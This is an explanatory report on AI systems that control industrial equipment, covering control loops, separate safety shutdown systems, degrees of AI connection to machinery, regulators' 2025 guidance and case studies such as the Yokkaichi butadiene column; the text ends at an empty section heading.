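# AI That Controls Physical Machinery: Human Roles, Safety Certification and Responsibility in Industrial Control

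## How an industrial plant is controlled and kept safe

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical processes, such as the temperature of a furnace, the pressure in a pipeline or the path of a robot arm. The computers and devices that monitor or change physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office information technology. Refineries, factories and utilities have used statistical models and machine learning alongside OT for years, mostly to forecast, classify and advise. Some newer AI systems change process settings, open valves or drive robots without a person approving each action.

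A plant that adds AI to control its machinery already has layers of automatic control, separate equipment for shutting the process down, and an established division of work among several trades and companies.

### The control loop

The example throughout is a distillation column in an invented plant, and all the plant's numbers are illustrative. The column is a tall vessel that separates a mixture of liquids by boiling point. At the base, a steam-heated exchanger called the reboiler boils the liquid. Vapour rises, grows richer in the lighter component and reaches a condenser at the top, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called the reflux, runs back down through the rising vapour, and contact between the two separates the mixture. *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations*, a 2010 conference paper, notes that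 a great deal of energy enters at the bottom and has to leave at the top, so a failure along the way can overpressure the column.

Suppose the setpoint, or target temperature, near the base is 120 °C. A sensor measures 118 °C and sends the reading to a controller. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get an error of two degrees, then calculates a new position for the steam valve. The valve is the actuator, the device that changes the physical process. It opens slightly, more liquid boils, and the temperature rises. Then the sensor measures again and the cycle repeats. Such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

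The standard calculation inside the controller is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

output = Kp × error + Ki × (error accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

If Kp is 1.5 per cent of valve travel per degree, an error of two degrees opens the valve by three percentage points at once. The accumulated term keeps adjusting the valve for as long as any error remains, and the rate term damps oscillation. A control engineer tunes the loop by choosing the three constants, and can use them to predict how the loop will respond.

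One control loop can also set the target for another. The temperature controller may send a setpoint to a second, faster controller, which adjusts the valve to hold the steam flow at that setpoint. Software that can write the first controller's setpoint, including AI, can therefore move valves it isn't directly connected to.

### Controllers, screens and alarms

A small control loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and drives actuators. A refinery or chemical plant typically has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. Spreading the work this way limits how much of the plant a single fault can affect. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment is spread over long distances, use a related design called supervisory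 control and data acquisition (SCADA).

The operator in the control room works through screens called the human-machine interface, which show the current state and recent history of the process and let the operator change setpoints or take manual control of a valve. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator to act. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes most alarms as a way to let the operator correct a problem before the safety equipment has to carry out an emergency shutdown. But a serious upset can cause an alarm flood, with more alarms than anyone can act on, so designers rank alarms and suppress redundant ones. Even in a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to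 one in a hundred.

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the field devices up to the company's business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with American partners and agencies from six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level. The table combines those examples with the distillation plant.

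| Level | Equipment | In the distillation plant | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Temperature and pressure sensors, steam and reflux valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Steam-flow controller | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | DCS, SCADA, operator's screens | Control-room screens for the column | Early detection of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
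| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Archive of measurements from the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Orders, planning, accounts | Language models and agents for office workflows, analysis of exported plant data |

Nearly every entry in the last column ends with a person reading something. The exceptions are at level 1, where a small model may itself balance loads or keep equipment in a safe condition.

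### Why the safety system stands apart

The loops, controllers and screens described so far make up the basic process control system, which keeps a process at its setpoints. A hazardous plant may also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes a simple case in which pressure sensors on a vessel feed a safety controller, which closes a shutdown valve. Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip.

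Summers writes in *The evolution of plant automation* that the control system exists to meet production and quality targets, while the SIS protects people, the environment and the equipment. She adds that modern control systems are far more robust than their predecessors, but that this has not made them fit to do both jobs.

A trip that shares parts with the controller can fail along with it. If the temperature sensor on the column freezes at 110 °C, the controller will keep opening the steam valve to correct an error that does not exist, and a trip that read the same sensor would not activate. A trip that ran on the same computer would be lost if that computer crashed, and one that relied on the same steam valve could do nothing if the valve had jammed open. HSE therefore counts a control-system failure as an event that can start an accident, and does not count the control system as protection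 against one. A plant also may not claim that its ordinary control equipment fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

Engineers call a single cause that disables several pieces of equipment a common cause failure. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from The 61508 Association, a functional safety industry group, lists avoiding such failures first among the reasons to separate the SIS from the control system. It also lists more practical reasons. Engineers change the control system far more often than the SIS, and separation lets them do so without revisiting the safety analysis each time. Separation also makes the SIS easier to test and assess, and harder for an intruder in the control network to reach. A plant owner who retrains an AI controller every few months adds to the changes in the control system, and separation keeps those changes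 away from the shutdown logic.

Plants vary in how fully they separate control from safety. Older plants often have an air gap, with different suppliers, networks and engineering computers for the two systems. Integrated designs, which The 61508 Association found increasingly common by 2017, keep separate logic for each system but share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. A few plants run both systems in one controller. Suppliers can justify these arrangements with diverse hardware and independent certification, but the association also warns of a human weakness, because one team may end up designing, modifying and maintaining both systems. A claim that an AI controller "cannot touch" the safety system therefore needs to be checked against the plant's design.

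### The vocabulary of functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses an electric motor as an example. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

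A safety function is the specific job that the equipment must do. In IEC's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, and a brake must stop the blade within a second when someone lifts the cover by more than 5 mm. How reliably the brake must do this is a separate requirement, which depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

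A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. Many safety functions in process plants go a long time without one, and HSE's low-demand category covers those that face no more than one a year. A fault in a shutdown valve can therefore go unnoticed for months, until a test or an emergency reveals it.

A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can do no harm. Reaching it often means removing energy, by cutting the power to a motor or closing a steam valve. For some processes, this is not enough. A reaction that generates its own heat may need cooling or a chemical inhibitor after everything else has stopped, in which case the pumps and power supplies needed to provide them are also part of the safety system.

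The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliable a safety function must be, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each level allows roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below it. The grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a certified controller alone is not enough for a trip to reach SIL 2. EEMUA's *Basic Process Control System*, a glossary entry from an engineering users' association, defines the basic process control system as one that performs no safety instrumented function with a claimed level of SIL 1 or above.

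### Who does what before AI arrives

The operator runs the process hour by hour, watching the screens, adjusting setpoints within allowed limits, responding to alarms, and starting the process up and shutting it down. Where a safety function relies on the operator's action, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system, and the system's reliability figure includes the chance of human error.

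Control engineers design and tune the loops. They also usually manage the control network, whereas an IT department would manage an office network. NIST warns that treating the two kinds of network alike can be disastrous, because even a restart that would be routine for an office computer may be unacceptable for one controlling a live process.

Safety engineers work through the hazards with operators and other specialists, decide which ones need a safety function, and set the integrity level of each function. Maintenance technicians then keep the equipment at that level by calibrating sensors, repairing faults and testing the trips from end to end. Valves need particular attention because their actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

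Other companies supply the equipment and put it together. According to slides from ISASecure, a certification scheme for industrial cybersecurity, the product supplier develops and supports components, and the integrator designs and deploys the working installation. The supplier keeps its influence long after delivery, because OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes with only one vendor able to support it. NIST notes that a plant can lose that support if it installs third-party software without the vendor's approval. An AI controller from another company counts as third-party software.

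The plant owner, the company that runs the site and employs the operators, is accountable for the whole plant. It also runs the management of change, the formal review required before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. The main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries (IEC, 2016) specifies what must be done but expressly does not specify who must do it. Safety planning, project management and national regulations determine whether the designer, supplier, contractor or plant owner is responsible for each task. If an AI developer is added, the tasks have to be divided again.

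### Three kinds of AI

Predictive models are the most established kind of AI in industry. They learn from past measurements to estimate values that cannot yet be measured or are expensive to measure, such as product purity an hour from now or the remaining life of a pump bearing. A prediction controls the plant only when someone connects it to a setpoint.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, often in a simulator. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for results such as pure product and low steam use, and adjusts itself until its actions score well. Like a PID controller, the trained controller takes in measurements and puts out settings, but its behaviour depends on what may be thousands of learned values instead of three constants. Myklebust and colleagues note that with trained models of all kinds, the engineers' specification reaches the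 model only indirectly, through data, and nobody can easily explain a given output.

An AI agent is software that plans actions and carries them out through tools. Here it is usually built on a language model. In a plant, its tools might search maintenance records, run a simulation or write a setpoint. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. According to CISA, language models are typically used at the business levels of the Purdue model and predictive models at levels 0 to 3.

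Older sources tend to treat direct control by AI as more unusual. HSE's undated guidance, whose references are mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, describes any learning system that directly controls a process as novel and calls for a specific assessment of the risks. But in 2024, Myklebust and colleagues still expected AI to be used inside safety functions only in rare cases.

### The column when its cooling fails

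In the invented plant, an AI controller trained by reinforcement learning runs on a server beside the DCS. Once a minute it reads the column's temperatures, pressure and flows and writes new setpoints for steam and reflux, which the ordinary control loops carry out. Operators do not approve the changes, so this is closed-loop AI control. The DCS rejects any large jump in the steam setpoint, in keeping with the University of Waterloo's advice to change a column's heating in small steps to keep the pressure steady.

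The column normally runs at 10 bar. Then the cooling-water pump stops. The steam flow to the reboiler hasn't changed, so vapour keeps rising, but the condenser no longer turns it into liquid, and the pressure climbs by half a bar a minute.

| Time after the fault | Pressure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 bar | Cooling water stops |
| 2 minutes | 11 bar | Alarm sounds in the control room |
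| 6 minutes | 13 bar | The SIS trips and shuts off the steam |
| 10 minutes | 15 bar | Without a trip, the column reaches its design pressure and the relief valve opens |

The process safety time is the time from a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. If reaching the design pressure counts as the hazardous event, that time is ten minutes. The operator has four of those minutes, between the alarm and the trip, to respond.

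These times are roughly realistic. In *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021) simulated the same fault on two columns at a Malaysian refinery. In the larger column, high pressure cut off the steam after about seven minutes, and the relief valves opened at about nine. In the other, the steam went off after three to four minutes and the valves opened after about five. The plant rewrote its procedure to require operators to isolate the larger column within two minutes of the high-pressure alarm and the other within one minute, although an industry benchmark for a comfortable operator response time is ten minutes.

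The relief valves opened even with the steam off because both columns had other reboilers heated by another unit. *Distillation Columns Risk Assessment* points out that stored heat can have a similar effect, so that some columns keep producing vapour after the steam valve has closed. The invented column is heated only by steam and stores little heat, so its trip is enough to stop the rise.

The example column is also better equipped than many real ones. The safety consultancy Kenexis says in *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column…* that well-designed columns almost never have an instrumented trip against overpressure and rely on mechanical safeguards instead. The example has both a trip and a relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open without any software.

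The AI controller's training may not have included a cooling failure. The controller might cut the steam early enough to make the trip unnecessary, or it might increase the steam and cause the trip sooner. The trip works the same way in either case. It has its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve on the steam line, and the AI controller cannot change the 13-bar limit or reopen the valve. The trip does not reset itself when the pressure falls, so the steam stays off until a person restores it.

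## The difference between AI that informs people and AI that moves equipment

The AI controller on the distillation column writes new steam and reflux setpoints once a minute, and nobody approves them. Depending on how it is connected, the same trained model could show its numbers to the operator or send them straight to the valves. How much damage a wrong number can do depends largely on that choice.

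### Five degrees of connection

A plant can connect a model to its equipment at five levels, which differ in what the model's output can change. Suppose a column needs 10 tonnes of steam an hour and the model calculates 12.

| Degree | Where the output goes | What the wrong output does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading data only | A forecast or report | The steam forecast is too high, and the column runs as before |
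| 2. Advising a person | The operator's screen | The operator sees a recommendation of 12 tonnes and accepts or rejects it |
| 3. Changing setpoints within fixed limits | The steam-flow controller, after checks in the DCS | The DCS rejects the jump from 10 to 12, but a smaller error would pass |
| 4. Driving actuators directly | The steam valve | The valve opens too far within seconds |
| 5. Rewriting control logic | The program inside the controller | Every later calculation follows the faulty program |

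The invented plant's controller works at the third degree. Suppose the DCS accepts only steam setpoints that are between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour and differ from the previous one by no more than 0.2. A setpoint of 12 fails both checks. But a model that overestimates the steam needed minute after minute can raise the setpoint from 10 to 11 in five permitted steps, giving the column a tenth more steam than it needs. The DCS would not detect this error, although its limits would keep it from growing larger.

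A model that drives the steam valve directly bypasses the steam-flow controller, which used to correct for changes in the steam supply. If the supply pressure rises, the model has to close the valve slightly, and in time. Engineers also have to rebuild the range and step limits somewhere between the model and the valve. According to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, AI controlled a butadiene column in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. Operators there had been working two critical valves by hand because the existing control systems did not handle them well. Researchers are also trying language models in this role. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that translates raw PLC signals into labelled events and agents that respond with control commands in a continuous cycle.

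Rewriting the control logic changes how the plant responds to everything afterwards. If an AI agent misplaces a decimal point and sets the temperature controller's Kp to 15 instead of 1.5, an error of two degrees will move the steam valve by 30 percentage points instead of three. The mistake may go unnoticed while the temperature stays at its setpoint. It remains after the AI is disconnected, because it is now part of the controller's own program.

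Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, present a system of this kind from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. An engineer chats with a language model, which writes PLC programs and can load them onto the controller of a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The software has four levels of access: advice, writing code, compiling it and deploying it. The engineer starts the compilation and must confirm each deployment. A successful compilation shows only that the program is valid code, and they note that checking whether it works correctly requires hardware tests or expert review. The model also could not work out the machine's layout from the lists of signals, so the engineers had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran. Once the engineer confirms a program, it runs without anyone approving the machine's individual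 movements.

Another scale, in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), grades agents by ability, from assistants up to agents that improve their own skills through long experience. Ability does not determine whether a system can move equipment, because an engineer can connect a one-line formula to a valve and give the most capable agent read-only access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* grades systems by who makes the decision. A recommendation that a person vets and carries out counts as "collaboration". When the algorithm both decides and acts, the level is "operation" if a person oversees it and "fully autonomous" if nobody does. Neither scale shows whether an output passes through limits before it reaches the equipment.

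### What changes as the connection tightens

The most immediate difference is that when AI moves equipment, its errors have physical effects before anyone reads them. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a paper from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, divides AI whose failure could seriously affect safety mainly by whether people can verify its output before it is acted on. For some systems, verification may be technically possible but take too long to be useful. The column's controller produces 1,440 pairs of setpoints a day, and checking them all would take eight hours if each pair took 20 seconds.

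Some physical errors are also permanent. The operator can reduce excess steam, and the column will recover. But impure product that has flowed into a storage tank contaminates the product already there, and vapour that has escaped through the relief valve cannot be recovered.

Timing also affects safety when AI controls equipment. An operator can ignore a late recommendation, but a late control action still moves the valve. After the cooling failure, the column's pressure climbs by half a bar a minute, so an output calculated from readings two minutes old is based on a pressure one bar too low. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control Concepts*, showed the general effect with a simulated controller that received readings only at intervals and kept acting on the last error between them. The system became increasingly unstable as the intervals lengthened.

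The plant also has to decide what happens when no output arrives. Freilich called a computer "fail safe" if it left the process at its last settings when it shut down. That works well enough for the column in normal running, but during a cooling failure, holding the steam at its last setting drives the pressure up.

Finally, a model that acts on the plant changes the data it will receive next. If the AI controller adds steam whenever the incoming mixture is hard to separate, the plant's archive will show heavy steam use and difficult mixtures together. A model that learns from the archive may then confuse their effects. If the controller always keeps the column in a narrow range, it gathers no data about conditions outside that range.

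One remedy is to experiment on the running plant. James, McDermott and colleagues (2008), in *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, describe how their company, NeuCo, did this at a coal-fired power station in Illinois. NeuCo's software used neural networks, models that learn relationships from data, to adjust the distribution of fuel and air in the boilers every few minutes. It could also move a seldom-used air damper in one direction and measure the effect on nitrogen oxide emissions. If emissions fell, the software kept the change; otherwise, it moved the damper the other way. After testing each damper in turn, it moved them all together in the directions that had reduced emissions. These trials gave the neural networks data that normal operation would not have produced, but each trial physically changed a working boiler.

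### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

In December 2025 guidance, CISA and other agencies, nine in total from seven countries, distinguish "passive" AI systems from "active" ones that directly influence control. A plant can feed a passive system's recommendations into its existing management of change. The agencies urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Citing safety and delays, they advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decisions. They don't say how much active control is acceptable.

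The guidance covers all five degrees. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. They also want plants to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they do.

Passive systems can have a stronger safeguard. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), one of the nine agencies, lists pushing data out of the OT environment to a separate AI system among the main measures. If the data can travel only outwards, the model's output cannot reach a controller unless a person carries it there. A closed-loop controller cannot have this protection because it needs a data path back in. The guidance also covers passive systems in more detail, and both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance.

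The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can produce plausible but false answers. By that standard, a language model could summarise the column's alarms from the previous night, but it should not decide whether to restore the steam after a trip. CISA and its partners add that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They do not specify which humans, but they advise plant owners to agree roles with suppliers and integrators and to write AI terms into contracts.

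The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. It defines AI broadly, as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, so a system labelled AI may or may not be able to move equipment. The agencies even count some safety instrumented systems and ladder logic, the traditional diagram language for programming PLCs, as AI that does not learn, although they concentrate on machine learning, language models and agents.

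### When operators accept nearly all the advice

One objection to the distinction is that an operator who accepts every recommendation only adds a delay between the model and the valve. As early as 1959, Freilich described computers that calculated a plant's yields and heat balances so that the operator could adjust the controllers at once, and he described the control loop as closed "through the operator". People also tend to trust automated advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

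An approval button is therefore weak evidence that a model only advises. Suppose the column's model makes 100 recommendations a week, five of them wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those five and one who rejects five at random both have an acceptance rate of 95 per cent, but the second lets nearly all the wrong advice through. A plant has to measure how much bad advice its operators catch to know whether the model is only advising them.

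Even carefully considered advice can be dangerous. Lee and White imagine an AI system that studies maintenance records at a nuclear plant and suggests which turbine work to cut back. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often without good cause, and each trip can shut down the reactor and place an unnecessary demand on its safety systems. The AI never touches a control and the staff have plenty of time to check its advice, but nobody thought to look for this consequence. It therefore makes sense to assess the severity of a failure separately from the AI's autonomy, as Lee and White do by putting the two on separate axes.

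Still, advice has no effect on the plant until someone acts on it. If the operator leaves the desk, the recommendations go unread and nobody adjusts the steam, whereas a closed-loop controller keeps adjusting it. Freilich saw this dependence on the operator as a strength of advisory computers, because if the computer failed, the plant was no worse off than before it had one, and the operator could still deal with unusual situations.

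### When the automation learns

The other objection is that machines have moved industrial equipment without human approval for decades, so the new element may be learning. The history largely supports this. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) dates the first industrial computer installation, which only monitored a power plant in Louisiana, to September 1958. Six months later, a computer at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was reading 103 measurements and controlling 14 outputs. Nine of these were setpoints for ordinary controllers, and the other five operated reactor feed valves directly. By November 1962, a computer at an ICI soda ash plant in Lancashire was running 98 control loops. Counting the advisory computers that Freilich described, industry had reached four of the five degrees by the end of 1962. Researchers were already studying an early relative of software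 that rewrites control logic, called "adaptive control", in which a system changes its own mathematical model as the process changes.

The NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy by where the rules come from. Automation follows rules that someone set in advance, as the column's trip does when it shuts off the steam at 13 bar. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The AI controller might shut off the steam at a combination of temperature, pressure and flow that no engineer chose.

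But learned control isn't new either. A 1998 conference paper, *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*, describes a neural network product that gave advice on boilers of 146 to 800 megawatts. At several sites it also changed the combustion setpoints itself, and it retrained while the boilers ran. The software that James and colleagues installed at Baldwin adjusted the settings it could reach and advised the operators on the rest.

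The distinction is best applied to each connection rather than to a whole AI product, because one product can advise on one setting and control another. It is especially useful when the model has learned its behaviour from data. An ordinary control loop moves its valve without approval, but an engineer can examine its three constants beforehand and predict how it will respond. A learned model that only gives advice is harder to predict, but a person can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the plant. When a learned model controls the valve itself, the plant loses both checks and has to rely on fixed limits, testing and a separate trip.

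## How AI controllers and AI agents run industrial processes, and how well

Two kinds of AI now change the settings of industrial equipment without a person approving each change. Learned controllers use measurements to choose settings at regular intervals, and at least one has run a chemical plant's equipment for more than four years. Language-model agents read alarms, look for the fault that caused them and issue commands. There is much less evidence of how well these agents perform, and the most detailed results come from a simulated plant.

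### Planning with a model and learning from a reward

The established way to control a process whose variables affect one another is model predictive control (MPC). Engineers build a mathematical model of the process, and at every step the software uses it to compare possible sequences of settings:

choose u₁ … u_N to minimise Σ [(yₖ − target)² + λ(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²], keeping every y and u within its limits

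Here u is the setting, such as the steam flow, and y is the predicted measurement, such as the temperature. N is the number of steps the software predicts ahead. The second term penalises abrupt changes, and λ sets how heavily. The controller applies only the first setting, then measures again and repeats the calculation. On the invented column, it might plan 30 minutes of steam but use only the first minute of the plan. If engineers set a pressure limit of 12 bar, the controller rejects every plan predicted to exceed it.

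Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation beforehand, in training. The result is a policy, a rule that turns measurements into settings, and the training software looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time:

choose the policy π to maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on. E stands for the average over many runs. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

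Suppose the column's reward each minute is minus the square of the temperature error in degrees, minus 0.5 times the steam flow in tonnes an hour. An error of two degrees with 10 tonnes of steam scores −9, and an error of one degree with 11 tonnes scores −6.5, so training favours the extra steam. If engineers raise the weight on steam from 0.5 to 4, the scores become −44 and −45, and training favours using less steam despite the larger error. Takamitsu Matsubara's institute in Nara developed an industrial form of reinforcement learning with the Japanese supplier Yokogawa. In a joint announcement by Yokogawa (2023) and its customer, he calls reward design the key to the method.

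MPC can rule out any plan that its model predicts will break a pressure limit, though the real pressure may still exceed the limit if the model is wrong. In basic reinforcement learning, high pressure only lowers the reward, so the learned policy may allow some of it when that brings savings elsewhere. Engineers can prevent this by setting fixed limits on the policy's output, as on the invented column, where the DCS enforces them.

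Reinforcement learning is attractive to plant operators mainly where older methods work poorly. Yokogawa (2022) says model-based control performs poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to machinery. But a policy that learns in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, so training it still requires a good model of the plant.

Some systems combine these methods. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes software that built its model from data and within a few hours could regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps the engineers' step-by-step recipe for a batch reactor and uses reinforcement learning only to adjust the numbers in it. Engineers can still read the recipe, and in simulation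 the method came close to the best possible performance with much less training data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's data centres went from AI advice to direct AI control in two years. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory stage. Engineers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could screen out recommendations that would break an operating limit. Google says the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. Its chart of a typical test day shows the ratio falling when staff turned the recommendations on and jumping back up when they turned them off.

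Operators liked some of what they learned from the system but told Google that its advice took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version, in which the data centre sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to the cloud every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence actions, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. A local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. This method is close to model predictive control (MPC), but it uses a learned model instead of equations written by engineers.

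Operators still set the limits and could switch the cooling from AI control back to ordinary rules at any time. By Google's figures, the saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. The 30 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 40 per cent, because it measures energy per unit of cooling against past performance. Google also kept the direct controller within a narrower operating range, giving up some possible savings for safety.

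### The column at Yokkaichi

Reinforcement learning has a longer record at Yokkaichi, on the butadiene column where operators used to adjust two critical valves by hand. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which originally belonged to the chemical company JSR. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, reports that operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. ENEOS kept its ordinary controllers where they already worked well.

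The companies brought the AI into the plant in stages:

1. **Simulation.** Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and the software learned a policy there.
2. **Checks against data.** Engineers compared the policy's choices with past operating records, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They then fed it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Engineers call this shadow running when the outputs go nowhere near the equipment. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain, or its energy saving unclear, the team went back to training.
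3. **Supervised trial.** For six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
4. **Handover.** The AI began setting the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block or stop unsafe operations, stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

The first long test ran for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Nobody had to take over from the AI, and all the product met its specification. The AI then stayed in use through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. After a maintenance shutdown, the plant kept the same model despite modifications to its equipment. Yokogawa announced the AI's formal adoption in March 2023, and Control Global reports that by 2026 it had been in use for more than four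 years without problems caused by the model.

Yokogawa reports a 40 per cent cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. The figure covers the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level. There is no comparison with a new MPC system on the same column, although the companies say that conventional methods could not control it.

People still monitored the column, set the AI's goals and limits, and ran the rest of the plant. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The AI also controlled a level that changes slowly enough for operators to manage with an adjustment every 15 minutes. Its four years of steady operation are strong evidence that AI can do slow jobs like this, but weak evidence that it can control a pressure that reaches its limit within ten minutes, as it does in the invented column when the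 cooling fails.

### New installations in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa's next large project, at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, used AI to control more equipment. Aramco and Yokogawa installed several AI controllers on the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In this unit, a liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the companies extended AI control in three phases until it covered the core of the process. The companies call the controllers agents, but trained them in a plant simulator, much as at Yokkaichi.

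The companies initially reported using 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, with much less manual intervention by operators. They were still evaluating the system in detail at the time.

AI control is also becoming a standard product. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from Le Fil IA, a French news service with AI-written articles, says Yokogawa made reinforcement-learning control a standard function of its CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026. The learned policy runs as a block inside the controller that also executes the ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens. On the invented column, the AI runs on a separate server, so the DCS can check each setpoint as it arrives. A plant that runs the policy and the ordinary loops in one controller has to make sure the same checks are still made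 before the policy's output reaches the valve.

Yokogawa has sold more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but that shows only how many plants might one day use the function. Other suppliers' announcements need the same caution. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but a launch isn't evidence of how well the system performs. Some products described as agents only advise. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes four AI agents that look for faults before the usual alarms sound and help staff resolve them.

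The newest models for factory robots replace programming that engineers used to do for each task. These robotic foundation models learn from many tasks or robots and then adapt to new ones with little extra engineering. Some turn camera images and written instructions directly into motor commands. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses 324 models that can handle objects against 149 requirements for industrial use, including safety, speed and the cost of fitting a model into a working installation. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers validated against experts' assessments.

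Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the requirements. They tended to be strong in one area, such as perception, and weak in others that a factory would also need. Two of the three researchers work for Siemens, which sells industrial automation, so they know the requirements well but also have a commercial interest in them. Their ratings measure the models' readiness on paper, and a plant owner would still need failure rates from robots on real production lines.

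### Agents that write the control program

An agent can also change a process by writing the program that runs it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, propose an "AI-native" design in which agents take over most of the engineering work. A person describes the task in words, and an agent writes the control program, tests it on a simulated plant, installs it, monitors its performance and rewrites it when the requirements change. The finished program follows fixed rules, so the language model does not choose each movement of a valve or motor.

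They demonstrated the agent on a sorting line where coloured lights represented the conveyor motor, the product sensor and the robot arm. The agent, built on the language model DeepSeek V4, wrote and installed a working program for a single type of product, then modified it to sort several types. Nobody intervened after giving the instructions. In Kersting and Benndorf's system, by contrast, an engineer had to confirm each program before it ran.

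Liu and colleagues argue that fixed logic keeps the actuators safe and predictable. Fixed logic does make a program easier to test, but it doesn't remove mistakes in the program. Their second sorting task also relies on a vision model to recognise the product, so a recognition error would send the arm to the wrong place even if the program were flawless. They name verifying AI-written programs, including their timing, as a major unsolved problem.

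### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

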